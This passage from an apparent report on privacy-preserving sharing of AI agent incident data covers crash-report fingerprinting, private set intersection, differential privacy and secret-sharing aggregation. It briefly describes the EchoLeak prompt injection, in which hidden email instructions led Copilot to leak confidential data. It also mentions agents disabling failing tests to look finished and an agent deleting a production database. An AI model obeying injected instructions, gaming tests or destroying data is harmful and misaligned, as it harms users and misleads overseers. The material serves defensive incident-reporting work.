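Coarser records are less useful when a tool proves unsafe, because an entry like "database tool" doesn't show whether a company has version 1.8. But the vendor could warn affected deployers without collecting their full inventories. It could publish the name of the unsafe version, and each deployer's software could check for it in the inventory kept there. The vendor would need only a count in return. This seems better than a central database of full records, though it depends on deployers keeping their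 inventories up to date.

Whoever publishes the totals can also hide any figure that describes fewer than, say, 10 organisations. That would keep the lone company in the hospital example out of the tables. But it would not protect members of a larger group who all have the same weakness. If a table shows that all 12 organisations in a group run agents without approval, it reveals this about each of them.

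Subtracting one month's figures from the next can reveal one organisation's settings even when every count meets the minimum group size. Suppose a vendor reports that 41 organisations in one industry sent inventories in October, and that 17 of them let agents change production databases without approval. In November, the vendor announces a new customer in that industry, and the figures become 42 and 18. All four numbers are well above 10. But if none of the other organisations changed its settings, the increase shows that the new customer lets its agents change production databases without approval.

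The same thing can happen within a single table. If the worldwide total is 212 and the published figures for individual countries add up to 211, the one country with a hidden figure must have exactly one such organisation. Statistical offices often hide a second country's figure, which prevents this subtraction but not comparisons between months. An attacker could also register nine fake organisations with the same rare combination as the target. The group would then reach the minimum of 10, and the attacker could subtract the nine fake records from whatever the vendor published about the group.

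A publisher can make all this harder by verifying who takes part, rounding the figures and releasing the same few tables only once or twice a year. But it can't anticipate every pair of totals that someone might subtract, or what that person already knows. Differential privacy protects better because its guarantee covers all the published totals together.

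## Can failures be matched across companies by fingerprint, as in crash reporting?

Companies could match faults by fingerprint, much as software makers have matched crashes for decades. The method works less well for AI agents because an agent's mistake, unlike a crash, usually doesn't happen at a particular place in a program. A fingerprint also hides less information than its scrambled appearance suggests.

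### How Windows counts crashes

Microsoft launched Windows Error Reporting in 1999, and its designers described its first ten years in *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009). By 2009, the system ran on about a billion computers, and its roughly 60 servers could process more than 100 million reports a day.

When a program crashes, Windows builds a label from a few fields. They are the name, version and build time of the program, the same three facts about the component that failed, and the position of the crashing instruction within that component. Reports with the same label go into one "bucket", which would ideally hold every report of one bug and no others. If the user consents, the computer then goes through up to four steps:

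1. It sends the label, which Microsoft counts, and learns whether Microsoft wants more data.
2. If so, it asks which data.
3. It uploads them.
4. It confirms that it has finished and asks whether a fix exists.

Over 90% of reports end after the first step because Microsoft already has enough data about their buckets. By default, the service tries to collect only three memory dumps per bucket every 30 days. A memory dump is a copy of some or all of the computer's memory at the time of the crash. Programmers who need more dumps can request them for a particular bucket, and one team collected 100,000 to track down a set of freezes.

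A few buckets receive most of the reports. The top 500 accounted for 65% of all reports from Windows Vista, and for 58% after a service pack had fixed some of the most common bugs. In a test version of Office, a quarter of the Excel reports fell into 0.2% of the buckets, while another quarter was spread over 88% of them. The 2011 version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* adds that the top 20 bugs caused 30% to 50% of the reports from that Office test version.

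The totals were useful even for known faults. In 2007, Microsoft noticed a cluster of crashes on computers with a particular processor. The manufacturer had already documented the fault but did not know how common it was until it saw Microsoft's figures. It then released a fix, and within two days the number of reports fell to 20% of its peak. In another case, 96% of the computers with a certain crash had the same third-party driver, far above its market share, and the driver's maker eventually found the bug in its own code. A vendor could look for similar patterns by combining agent fingerprints with capability inventories.

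However, counting reports can be misleading. During a malware outbreak in 2007, one computer sent 27,000 of them. For agents, counting affected organisations would be more reliable.

Some reports also end up in the wrong bucket. Glerum and colleagues estimated that this happened to up to 36.8% of PowerPoint reports and 17.7% of Outlook reports, mostly because one bug had produced several buckets. These figures are upper limits because they count every bucket with a single report as a mistake, on the assumption that real bugs always recur at Microsoft's scale. That assumption would be unsafe for agents, since a real fault that causes a few incidents per million sessions could easily appear only once in a small vendor's data.

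The opposite error, putting two different bugs in one bucket, was much less common. Microsoft keeps dumps of operating-system crashes for six months and corrects some of these errors by re-sorting the dumps with improved software. An agent vendor that kept only fingerprints could not do this, because it would have no record of the failures themselves to re-sort.

### Secrets in memory dumps

The label contains little private information, though in 2009 Windows sent it unencrypted, so anyone watching the network could have seen which program had crashed. Memory dumps are much riskier. Windows removes serial numbers from its reports, but Glerum and colleagues acknowledged that it could not reliably find personal information in a program's memory. They therefore limited how much memory Windows collected and what Microsoft's staff could use it for.

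Memory dumps and crash reports can contain passwords and other sensitive data. Satvat (2018), in *Crashing Privacy*, examined six years of leaked crash reports from a web browser and found 600 passwords, 9,000 email addresses and more than 20,000 session and token identifiers, some of which may give access to an account without a password. *Keep your memory dump shut* (2024) tested password managers and found that four of them left master passwords, stored passwords or both readable in memory dumps in all but one of the test scenarios.

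A more famous example is much less certain. In 2023, a hacking group based in China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. That September, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) attributed the theft to a crash dump. According to the report, a signing system crashed in April 2021, and a timing error left the key in the dump. Automated scans missed the key, and staff moved the dump to a debugging network that the hackers could later reach through an engineer's account.

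In March 2024, Microsoft added a correction to its published account, saying that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had told the board that it realised soon after publishing the account that it was inaccurate.

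The case is therefore not evidence that a crash dump leaked the key. But in its corrected account, Microsoft still concedes that its rules had not prohibited moving such dumps out of the secure environment, and that its scans for leaked credentials had limitations. Its leading theory is still that the key left the secure environment through an operational error and that the hackers found it in a debugging environment. Microsoft had not kept the logs that might have shown how the hackers got the key.

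An agent's transcript resembles a memory dump more than it resembles a crash label, because it contains whatever the agent happened to read.

### Building a fingerprint for an agent's fault

Suppose the coding agent at one of the 12 affected organisations in the earlier example deletes a shared folder along with some old build files. The deployer's software could compute a fingerprint in three steps.

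A failure's fingerprint uses fields that would be the same at another company with the same fault, such as the type of fault, the tool, the permission that allowed the action and the agent's version. It leaves out the prompt, the user and the folder name, which would differ at every company and are also the most private.

Next, it normalises the values, which means replacing each one with a standard term from a shared list:

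| Field | In the deployer's records | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Fault type | Deleted "atlas-billing/shared-build" without being asked | delete-outside-task |
| Tool | Bash 5.2 on build server 3 | shell |
| Permission | Standing approval for all shell commands | write-without-approval |
| Agent version | 4.2.1 enterprise | 4.2 |

Finally, it joins the four terms in a fixed order and hashes the result with SHA-256, a standard hash function that always produces a 64-character code. Any company that starts with the same four terms gets the same code, so the vendor could recognise the 12 events as one fault.

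Including the version in the fingerprint makes a fault that survives an update look like a new one, but the vendor needs the version to tell whether the update helped. The simplest solution is probably to leave it out of the fingerprint and send it alongside in readable form, since it reveals little by itself.

### What code scanners do

Tools that search source code for faults already attach fingerprints to their findings. Many use the format defined in OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0* (2019). Its schema, as reproduced on Hugging Face, distinguishes fingerprints that identify a finding on their own from partial fingerprints that only help identify it.

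GitHub, which hosts software projects, uses partial fingerprints to avoid reporting the same fault again after every scan. According to GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning*, the fingerprints let GitHub track a fault even when edits move the affected line. But the scanner has to use the same rule name and file path each time. If the path changes, GitHub closes the old alert and opens a new one.

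Matching partial fingerprints works within one project but not between companies, whose file paths have little in common. A partial fingerprint is also meant to accompany a full report. OASIS's *partialFingerprints* forbids tools from including anything in it that the recipient could work out from the rest of the file, but an agent vendor would not have the rest.

Even a single company can't always rely on comparing codes. In a 2018 discussion on the OASIS mailing list, one participant described a product that sometimes generated different identifiers for the same result, so it suggested likely matches that users had to confirm.

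Code scanning offers a useful model for normalisation. According to GitHub's *About SARIF output*, its CodeQL scanner by default groups results that share a location and a message template, even if the details filled into the template differ. Some security tools for agents also use the SARIF format. For example, the scanner in docs.rs' *agent-shield 0.8.7* checks agent extensions and gives each finding a fingerprint so that repeated scans don't produce duplicates. However, it examines code and configuration, which, unlike an agent's behaviour, stay the same between scans.

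### Why agents are harder to match

Windows groups crash reports largely by the position of the crashing instruction, which accounted for 68% of the buckets in a sample of 300 million reports. An agent's mistake has no equivalent position. Given the same request, the same agent might delete the shared folder with a shell command on one run, a short Python script on the next, and a file-management tool on a third. Its written explanation could also differ each time.

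In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on input from 23 experts to work out what companies should report when someone attacks an agent. They note that a vulnerability can arise from how several components interact, even if each works as expected. In that case, there may be no single faulty component to put in a fingerprint.

Changing one character of the input changes an exact hash completely, so small differences in how organisations record a failure prevent a match. Suppose that each of the 12 organisations records any given field in the standard way 90% of the time. All four fields would be standard in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of cases, so about 8 of the 12 fingerprints would match and the others would look like unrelated faults. With eight fields, only about 5 would match.

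Using fewer or broader fields would instead group different failures together. A fingerprint for "deleted files outside the task" would combine an agent that misread a folder link, one that obeyed instructions hidden in a web page, and one whose user had written a vague prompt. Each needs a different fix. An AI model could sort the findings into finer categories, but in the UK survey of agent tools, human validators disagreed with about a fifth of a model's labels even with only three categories.

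A similarity hash gives similar inputs similar codes, so it would tolerate small differences. But it would also let an outsider tell when a guess at the input was close. Sending two exact fingerprints, one broad and one detailed, seems a better compromise. The vendor could use the broad one to spot a cluster and the detailed one to see whether the cluster contained several faults.

Neither would stop a careful attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone who knows the reporting scheme could design attacks that don't show up in it. Using a different tool against each victim might be enough to avoid a fingerprint match.

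### Guessing what is behind a hash

Suppose the shared list has 50 types of fault, 2,000 tools, 100 permissions and 100 agent versions. That allows 50 × 2,000 × 100 × 100, or a billion, different findings. A single modern graphics card can calculate 10 billion hashes a second, so it could hash all of them in a tenth of a second. Anyone who obtained the fingerprints could then look up the finding behind each one.

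A deliberately slow hash would help only a little. If each calculation took a tenth of a second, 1,000 processor cores could hash the whole list in 28 hours. Each company could defeat the lookup by adding its own random value to the input, or by including details that an outsider couldn't guess, such as the name of a tool that only that company uses. Either change would also prevent fingerprints from matching across companies.

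Two companies can match failures by plain hash only if both can compute the hash without a shared secret, and an attacker can then compute it too. A deployer should therefore assume that sending a plain fingerprint reveals the fields behind it. Those fields contain no prompts or source code, but an attacker who also has the sender's name could learn from them which company lets its agent delete files without approval.

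### Keyed hashes and private set intersection

A keyed hash uses a secret key, so nobody without the key can test guesses about what a fingerprint stands for. If the deployers shared a key that the vendor didn't have, the vendor could still see that 12 fingerprints matched. But 10,000 organisations are unlikely to keep a key secret for long, and anyone who obtained it could test guesses against every fingerprint made with it. Even without the key, the vendor would learn which deployers had a fault in common and how common each one was. It might guess that the most frequent fingerprint stood for the bug it already heard about most often. Adding noise to published counts could hide small differences in them, but the vendor would still see the original fingerprints as they arrived.

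A separate organisation could hold the key instead, using a technique called an oblivious pseudorandom function. The deployer disguises its finding before sending it, the key holder applies the key, and the deployer removes the disguise to get the fingerprint. The key holder sees neither the finding nor the fingerprint. It can also limit how many requests each deployer makes. At 100 requests a day, an attacker would need about 27,000 years to test a billion guesses. The main weakness is that the vendor and the key holder could test guesses freely if they worked together.

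Private set intersection lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one common version, companies A and B turn each finding into a number *h* and choose secret exponents *a* and *b*. A sends *hᵃ* for each of its findings, and B raises each one to the power *b*. B sends *hᵇ* for each of its own, and A raises each one to the power *a*. Two findings produce the same final value, *hᵃᵇ*, only if they are identical.

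All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number. With the prime 23, *h* = 3, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, A sends 4, which B turns into 12, and B sends 13, which A also turns into 12. If B's finding had been 2 instead of 3, A would have got 16, and the companies would know that their findings differed. Real systems use numbers so large that neither company can feasibly work out the other's exponent, so neither can test guesses on its own computers.

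Each company still learns roughly how long the other's list is, and at least one learns which findings match. A dishonest company could also fill its list with thousands of invented findings to see which ones the other company has. Limiting list length makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

Comparing companies in pairs is also a poor way to discover rare faults. The 10,000 organisations would form almost 50 million pairs, and only about 1 in 760,000 of those pairs would contain two of the 12 organisations with the fault.

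Private set intersection would be more useful between a deployer and a vendor with a list of known faults. The deployer could learn that its problem had a fix without revealing its other findings. Windows offers a less private version of this service, and 47% of its reports of operating-system crashes lead to a software update. For faults that are already public, the vendor could publish the list and let deployers check it themselves. The cryptography is worth using mainly for faults that the vendor has not yet fixed and doesn't want to disclose.

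### What investigators need beyond a match

A match can show that 12 organisations have the same problem, but not what caused it. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. The public information shows that Copilot's filters failed, but not how the model handled the instructions. The model may have mistaken them for a request from the user, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

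To find out, investigators would need the full logs and a record of changes to Copilot's defences. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an incident into the system's design, the context it worked in, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. A fingerprint like the one above gives some information about the context but almost none about the design or the agent's errors. To rerun an incident, investigators would also need the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and the state of each tool at the time.

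The 17 elements listed in *Beyond Predictable Paths* include the autonomy an agent was allowed and the autonomy it exercised, as well as the tools it had available and the tools it used. They also cover everything the agent read and wrote, the chain of people or agents that delegated the task, and all messages between agents. The list is meant for attacks, but Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that it could also help describe agents in safety incidents.

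Some of this evidence is dangerous to hold, let alone share. The list includes the tokens an agent used to log in to tools, which a thief might be able to reuse. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish what a company should log from what it should disclose. An attacker might even cause an incident at a company to force it to reveal confidential information in its report. They favour broad categories over free text in standardised reports.

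### Asking for more only when needed

Staged collection, as in Windows Error Reporting, could supply some of this evidence without gathering it routinely. The vendor would receive only fingerprints at first. Once, say, five organisations had sent the same fingerprint, the vendor could publish a request for more information about it. Deployers' software would check for such requests, so the vendor wouldn't have to know which companies were affected. Each deployer could then decide whether to respond. Windows gives companies similar control by letting administrators send crash reports to their own server and forward only some of them to Microsoft.

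Microsoft's programmers once tested a theory about a bug by querying 10,000 memory dumps in the company's database. An agent vendor could instead send the query to the deployers, whose software would run it on their own logs. The query might check whether the agent had reached the deleted folder through a link from the project folder. If the answer was yes at 11 of the 12 organisations, the vendor would have a strong lead without seeing any prompts. Deployers should be able to read each query before running it, because the answers to enough yes-or-no queries could reveal a lot about a log.

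If the answers weren't enough, the vendor could ask two or three deployers to send redacted logs or reproduce the fault with invented files. Three logs from 12 incidents would be 25%, whereas Windows requests more data in fewer than 10% of cases. The share is higher because rare faults produce fewer duplicates that the vendor can skip.

The evidence must also still exist when the request arrives. Under Windows XP, Microsoft sometimes had to wait for a computer to crash again before it could collect a fuller dump, and the same crash might never recur. Windows Vista solved this by immediately saving a complete dump of each operating-system crash. It sent a short extract and kept the rest in case Microsoft asked for it.

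The same arrangement matters even more for agents, since an average organisation in the example might never see another incident. Ezell and colleagues note that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, but zero data retention applies to the vendor's copy, and the deployer may still have its own. Claude Code keeps its transcripts for only 30 days by default, and five matching fingerprints could take longer than that to accumulate. The deployer's software should therefore set the transcript aside as soon as it records a finding.

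## Can rare incidents be counted under differential privacy?

A count as small as 12 incidents among 10,000 organisations can remain useful under differential privacy, but only if the vendor adds noise to the total rather than to each organisation's answer. Even then, publishing too many figures a year would require enough noise to obscure the count, and a single serious incident would stay hidden however well the vendor designed the system.

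### What the guarantee promises

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. It can also limit what a written summary of many logs reveals, but a count is the simplest case. The definition compares two data sets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that only one of them includes a particular contributor. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

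P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

One contributor's data can make any published result at most e^ε times more or less likely. The limit applies in both directions because the two data sets can swap places in the formula. e^ε is 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 3,000 when ε is 8.

Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's agent caused an incident. If the vendor publishes a count with ε = 1, the competitor can become at most 73% sure. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%. These limits hold even if the competitor already knows every other organisation's data, so they also cover attacks that subtract one month's figures from the next.

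### Whose data to protect

The "contributor" in the definition could be a session, a user or a whole organisation, and the same ε gives very different protection in each case. If ε = 1 protects each session, an organisation with 300 sessions a month has a guarantee of only ε = 300 for all of them together, which is worthless. Protecting each user has the same flaw on a smaller scale. A deployer usually wants to hide that its agent had an incident at all, so the protected unit should be the organisation, including its subsidiaries and extra accounts. If these counted separately, each would leak a little more about the same company.

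Readers can easily mistake what unit an ε protects. The privacy blogger Ted, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, describes a paper based on Google's mobility data that gave an ε of 0.66 without clearly stating what it protected. After other researchers objected, the team behind the paper clarified that it covered whether a person had travelled between two particular areas in a given week, which is far less than everything the data revealed about that person.

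Statistics that protect whole businesses are less common. The US Census Bureau has published demonstration tables about businesses, with guarantees that depend on a business's size. Ted calculates that a firm with four employees and an annual payroll of $100,000 would have an ε of about 35, a much weaker guarantee than an ε of 1 for each organisation would give.

### Adding noise to the total, or to each answer

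In the running example, each of the 10,000 organisations holds one bit for the month, 1 if its agent caused an incident and 0 if not. Twelve of them hold a 1.

In the central model, a trusted collector receives all the bits, adds them up and publishes the total with noise. One organisation can change the total by at most 1, so the collector can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that shrink exponentially, with a scale of 1/ε:

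standard deviation = √2 × 1/ε = 1.4 when ε = 1

If the true count were 12, the published figure would be between 9 and 15 95% of the time. This error is smaller than the ordinary month-to-month variation in such a count, which has a standard deviation of about 3.5. Adding the privacy noise raises the standard deviation to 3.7, so the vendor would lose almost no precision.

The denominator would also remain usable with noise added. If the collector counted at most 3,000 sessions from any one organisation, noise at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 4,200 sessions, or 0.14% of the 3 million. The limit would undercount sessions from very large customers, and publishing the denominator would use additional privacy budget.

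The central model protects organisations from people who read the statistics, but not from the collector, which sees every bit. If the vendor is the collector, a deployer has to tell it about each incident and trust it with the information.

In the local model, each organisation randomises its own bit before sending it. The method comes from 1960s surveys that asked sensitive questions. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a version in which each respondent secretly flips a coin, answers truthfully if it lands on one side, and otherwise lets a second flip decide the answer. Respondents therefore tell the truth 75% of the time, which gives an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1.

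For ε = 1, each organisation would send its true bit with probability e/(1 + e), or 73.1%, and the opposite bit 26.9% of the time. The expected number of 1s is

12 × 0.731 + 9,988 × 0.269 ≈ 2,695

With no incidents at all, it would be 2,689. The whole signal is a difference of about 6 answers, while chance alone moves the number of 1s by about 44. The vendor could estimate the true count with the same correction as for an unreliable detector:

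estimate = (number of 1s − 2,689) ÷ (0.731 − 0.269)

standard deviation = 44.3 ÷ 0.462 ≈ 96

An estimate of 12 with an error of 96 is useless. For the vendor to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the count from zero, about 270 organisations would need to have an incident. If the share of organisations with an incident stayed the same, the vendor would need about 5 million organisations in total.

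A larger ε would make the count accurate but weaken privacy too much. At ε = 8, only about one organisation in 3,000 would send the wrong bit, and the error would shrink to 1.8. But the vendor would receive about 15 answers of 1, of which 12 would be true. If it assumed that every organisation answering 1 was affected, it would be right nearly 80% of the time.

Erlingsson and colleagues ran a real test at almost the same scale as the example. They collected the names of running programs from 10,133 Windows computers, with an ε of about 1.07 per report, to look for a malicious program. They found it, at an estimated 2.6% of the reports. With their settings, they had expected to detect only programs with a share of at least 1.5%. Incidents at 12 organisations in 10,000 are a share of 0.12%, which is well below that threshold.

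### How repeated releases use up the budget

If a collector published the same month's count 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the figures and cut the error from 1.4 to 0.14. Differential privacy accounts for this through composition. In its simplest form, the ε values of all releases about the same contributor add up. An organisation that wants a total ε of 1 for the year therefore has to divide it among everything the collector publishes:

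| Releases in a year | ε for each figure | Standard deviation of the noise | Average true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annual total | 1 | 1.4 | 144 |
| Quarterly totals | 1/4 | 5.7 | 36 |
| Monthly totals | 1/12 | 17 | 12 |
| Monthly totals in 20 categories | 1/240 | 339 | 0.6 |

The last row assumes that an organisation could have an incident in every category every month. Monthly totals are too noisy to be useful, and splitting them by category raises the noise to hundreds of times the average count. An annual total would be very accurate, but it would arrive too late to warn anyone about a faulty update.

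Adding up ε assumes the worst case, and Ted notes that it gives only loose bounds. Tighter methods rely on many small leaks being unlikely to all support the same conclusion. They usually need a slightly weaker guarantee with a second number, δ, which is roughly the probability that the limit set by ε fails. With δ at one in a million and noise drawn from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, the noise on each of the 240 figures falls from 339 to about 65. For 12 monthly totals, it falls only from 17 to about 15. Tighter accounting helps most when there are many releases, but in both cases the remaining noise would still obscure a count of 12.

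Limiting what each organisation can contribute works much better. Suppose each organisation may report only one incident a year, in one category. Including or excluding an organisation then changes only one of the year's 240 figures, by 1. The collector can add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to every figure and still keep the total ε for the year at 1.

With such a limit, the collector could raise an alarm whenever a category reached 8 in a month. A real cluster of 12 would trigger it about 99% of the time, while noise alone would cause a false alarm roughly once in 25 years. The vendor would lose little data, since an average organisation in the example would go decades before its first incident. However, a deployer whose agent deleted files every month would appear only once, and a minor incident in January could use up its only report, leaving none for a disaster in June.

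Repetition is even more damaging in the local model. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that if one person answered the coin-flip survey 100 times and said yes 75 times, the chance that the true answer was no would be about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴. They addressed this by having the software randomise each value once, store the noisy version, and add fresh noise to it for each report. Even someone who collected reports forever would learn only the stored version.

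This works as long as the true value rarely changes. It would suit a permission in a capability inventory, such as whether agents can write to the production database, better than a bit that records whether this month had an incident.

### Splitting each answer between two servers

Secret sharing can produce a total almost as accurate as a trusted collector's without letting any one organisation see the answers. Each deployer's software splits its bit into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two servers run by different organisations. In this small example, all sums are remainders after division by 101:

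| Organisation | Bit | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| Second | 0 | 80 | 21 |
| Third | 1 | 54 | 48 |
| Total | 2 | 70 | 33 |

The first organisation's bit is 1. It picks 37 at random as server A's share and then chooses 65 as the other server's share, because 37 + 65 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. Server A learns nothing from 37, because the other share could just as well be 64, which would make the bit 0. Each server adds up the shares it receives. The two totals add up to 103, which leaves a remainder of 2, the number of organisations with an incident. A real system would use a much larger number than 101, so that the count of organisations couldn't reach it.

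Because neither server can see the bits, a dishonest or faulty client could send shares of 50 and add 50 incidents to the total. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's *Prio* (2017) prevents this by having each client also send a proof, split into shares in the same way, that its input is valid. For a bit *x*, the proof shows that *x*(*x* − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1.

Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) explains how the servers check such a proof. The client encodes its values of *x* in one polynomial, its values of *x* − 1 in a second, and the product of the two polynomials in a third. The servers evaluate their shares of all three at a random point and combine the results. If the client has cheated, the product of the first two values almost certainly won't equal the third. The servers learn nothing else about the bits.

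The proofs take little computation, so monthly reports from 10,000 organisations would be a trivial load. *Prio* reports that a client needed 26 milliseconds to prepare answers to 434 yes-or-no questions, and the servers needed under 2 milliseconds to process them. Computing private sums on five servers around the world was 5.7 times slower than collecting data without any privacy, while an earlier kind of proof made it 267 times slower.

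Secret sharing doesn't replace differential privacy, because an exact total can still expose an organisation through subtraction. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each server could add its own noise before releasing its sum. One honest server's noise would then protect the organisations even if the other server added none. At ε = 1, the noise from both servers would have a combined standard deviation of about 2, so a count of 12 would still be useful.

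Their protocol, DAP, is a draft standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules. Under DAP, the client encrypts one share for each server and uploads both to the "leader", which forwards the second share to the "helper". The servers check the proofs and add up the valid shares. A "collector", which could be the agent vendor, then requests the two sums and combines them. The servers refuse the request if the batch contains too few reports, and they may count each report only once.

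DAP is nearly finished but is not yet a standard. Draft 20 appeared on 21 October 2026. The working group has reached consensus, but the draft is still waiting for the write-up that precedes the IETF's final review, a step originally planned for December 2023. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), the companion document that defines the validity checks, is also still a draft. Differential privacy is optional in DAP, and a separate IETF draft (2023) describes how to add it.

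Several of the protocol's known weaknesses matter for incident reports:

- The two servers could reconstruct every bit if they worked together. A vendor should therefore not run both, or store both sets of shares with the same cloud company.
- A proof shows that a bit is valid, not that it is true. A deployer could always send 0, and someone who registered fake organisations could send as many 1s as they liked.
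- Either server can corrupt the total, because the result is correct only if both follow the protocol.
- The leader can see who sends a report, even though it can't read it. If deployers reported only when something went wrong, the upload itself would reveal the incident. Every organisation should therefore report every month, usually with a 0.

Secret sharing is also awkward for data other than numbers, such as the fingerprints of findings, which a vendor would want to match. Poplar, a related method that DAP supports, finds strings that many clients hold without revealing the rare ones. It could show that a dozen organisations had sent the same fingerprint, if the threshold for revealing a string was well above any added noise.

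### What companies have deployed

Most large deployments of differential privacy have counted common events among millions of people, often with ε values above 1. The Apple, Microsoft and Census figures below come from Ted's list.

| System | Where the noise goes in | ε | What the ε covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's RAPPOR in Chrome | Each browser | 0.53 | One report |
| Apple's device statistics | Each device | 2 to 16, depending on the feature | One user's data for one day |
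| Microsoft's Windows app usage | Each computer | 1.67 | One user's data for six hours |
| Apple and Google's Covid statistics | Each phone | 8 | Not fully specified |
| US Census business tables | The total | About 35 | A business with four employees |

Google used RAPPOR to look for malware that had changed Chrome users' homepages. About 14 million browsers, whose users had agreed to send statistics, reported each day. By the formula in Erlingsson and colleagues' paper, the ε for an unchanging homepage could not exceed about 2.04, however many reports a browser sent. But Google could identify a homepage only if more than about 14,000 browsers shared it. Fewer than 0.5% of the 8,616 candidate addresses passed the statistical test. RAPPOR is now deprecated, according to Ted.

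Apple's most relevant use of differential privacy is finding websites that crash its Safari browser. This search shares a daily ε of 8 with a search for sites that drain the battery. An ε means little without the period it covers, and here simple addition would give an ε of 240 over 30 days. That is an upper bound, and Apple also removes identifying details and mixes reports together, which should improve the protection.

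LinkedIn gives each marketing query about its users an ε of 0.15 and caps each analyst's monthly total at 34.9. Repeating a query on the same day returns the same answer, so an analyst can't average out the noise.

Apple and Google used secret sharing to measure how well their Covid exposure alerts worked. Each phone randomised its data with ε = 8 and split it between a server at the US National Institutes of Health and one run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group. A third organisation, MITRE, combined the totals for health authorities.

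Mixing the answers from many phones hides each answer much better than its own noise does alone. For 100,000 phones, Apple and Google calculated an overall ε below 0.84, with a δ of one in 100,000 and an error of only about 6. But with 10,000 phones, the proven ε was still about 8 for any δ of one in 10,000 or less. The 10,000 organisations in the example are therefore too few for this approach, so the servers would have to add the noise themselves.

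The system was harder to run than one might expect from the mathematics. Geoghegan (2022) reports in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* that ISRG put the two servers on different companies' clouds so that nobody could reassemble the answers. As a result, one program needed four exchanges of credentials to fetch a file, and a mistake in setting them up could have undone the privacy protection. Testing was also difficult because corrupted intermediate data looked exactly like valid data. Apple and Google shut down exposure notifications in September 2023, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*.

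Mozilla has tried both approaches. In August 2017, *Usage of Differential Privacy & RAPPOR* (Fritzsche, 2017) announced a plan to test RAPPOR in Mozilla's Firefox browser, because product teams wanted to know which sites caused problems. By October 2023, Firefox was using DAP to split some of its statistics between a Mozilla server and one run by Divvi Up, ISRG's measurement service. Mozilla's *Data Collection* now lists DAP among the approved ways to collect sensitive data, for example to count visits to pages with a known fault.

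Mozilla abandoned a second project, an experiment in Firefox 128 that would have used DAP and differential privacy to tell advertisers how many people bought something after seeing an ad. The blog post *"Privacy-Preserving" Attribution* objected that users had to opt out and that the feature served the advertising industry. Mozilla's *A New Way for Advertising* conceded that the test had surprised some of the Firefox community and that the company needed to communicate better. According to Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*, the company never activated the feature and later removed it, because delays had made the results useless for the web standard they were meant to inform.

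An agent vendor could easily provoke the same reaction if it turned on incident reporting by default, even with sound cryptography. Deployers would want to know the ε, what it protects and for how long, and who runs the second server. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais et al., 2025) offers official US guidance on judging differential privacy claims. When NIST announced the guidelines, it called differential privacy relatively mature but said a lack of standards made it harder to adopt.

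A new version of Prio, which ISRG developed with Mozilla, could help enforce the limit of one incident per organisation. ISRG (2025) says this version works efficiently with differential privacy. It lets the servers check that the numbers in a report add up to no more than a set limit. That would stop a deployer from claiming incidents in all 20 categories at once, but the servers would need another way to enforce the limit from one month to the next.

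### The single grave incident

Differential privacy works best for frequent, mild events. The earlier example had 360 near misses a month. If each happened at a different organisation, monthly totals with a yearly ε of 1 would have a 95% interval of about ±14%, compared with ±10% without the added noise. That is accurate enough to show whether a new agent version had doubled the number of near misses.

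A single event is hard to detect in a differentially private count. Suppose an agent deletes a company's production database and all its backups, as happened at PocketOS, and the true monthly count of such deletions rises from its usual 0 to 1. If the vendor published the count with ε = 1 and investigated whenever the published figure reached 3, it would miss the deletion 93% of the time. With a threshold of 1, it would catch the deletion half the time, but it would also raise a false alarm in 18% of the months with no deletions. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because a figure that reliably revealed one organisation's incident would break the privacy guarantee.

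The deployer has to report an event this serious under its own name, as some laws already require for certain serious incidents, because the vendor needs to know whom to ask for the logs and other customers may need a warning within hours. A named report doesn't weaken the protection for anyone else in the monthly count, because the differential privacy guarantee holds for each organisation whatever a reader already knows about the others.

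## Can agent logs be summarised without leaking their contents?

AI models can summarise large numbers of logs with very few accidental leaks, but a determined attacker may be able to make such a system reveal private details. Differential privacy and secure hardware protect the logs better, but so far they work best for common patterns rather than the rare failures a vendor most needs to discover.

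Summaries are useful because counts cover only failures that someone has already identified. A count of files deleted outside the task would not show that agents had started switching off failing tests to make their code look finished. To discover a problem like that, a person or a model has to read sessions without limiting the search to known failures.

### How Clio works

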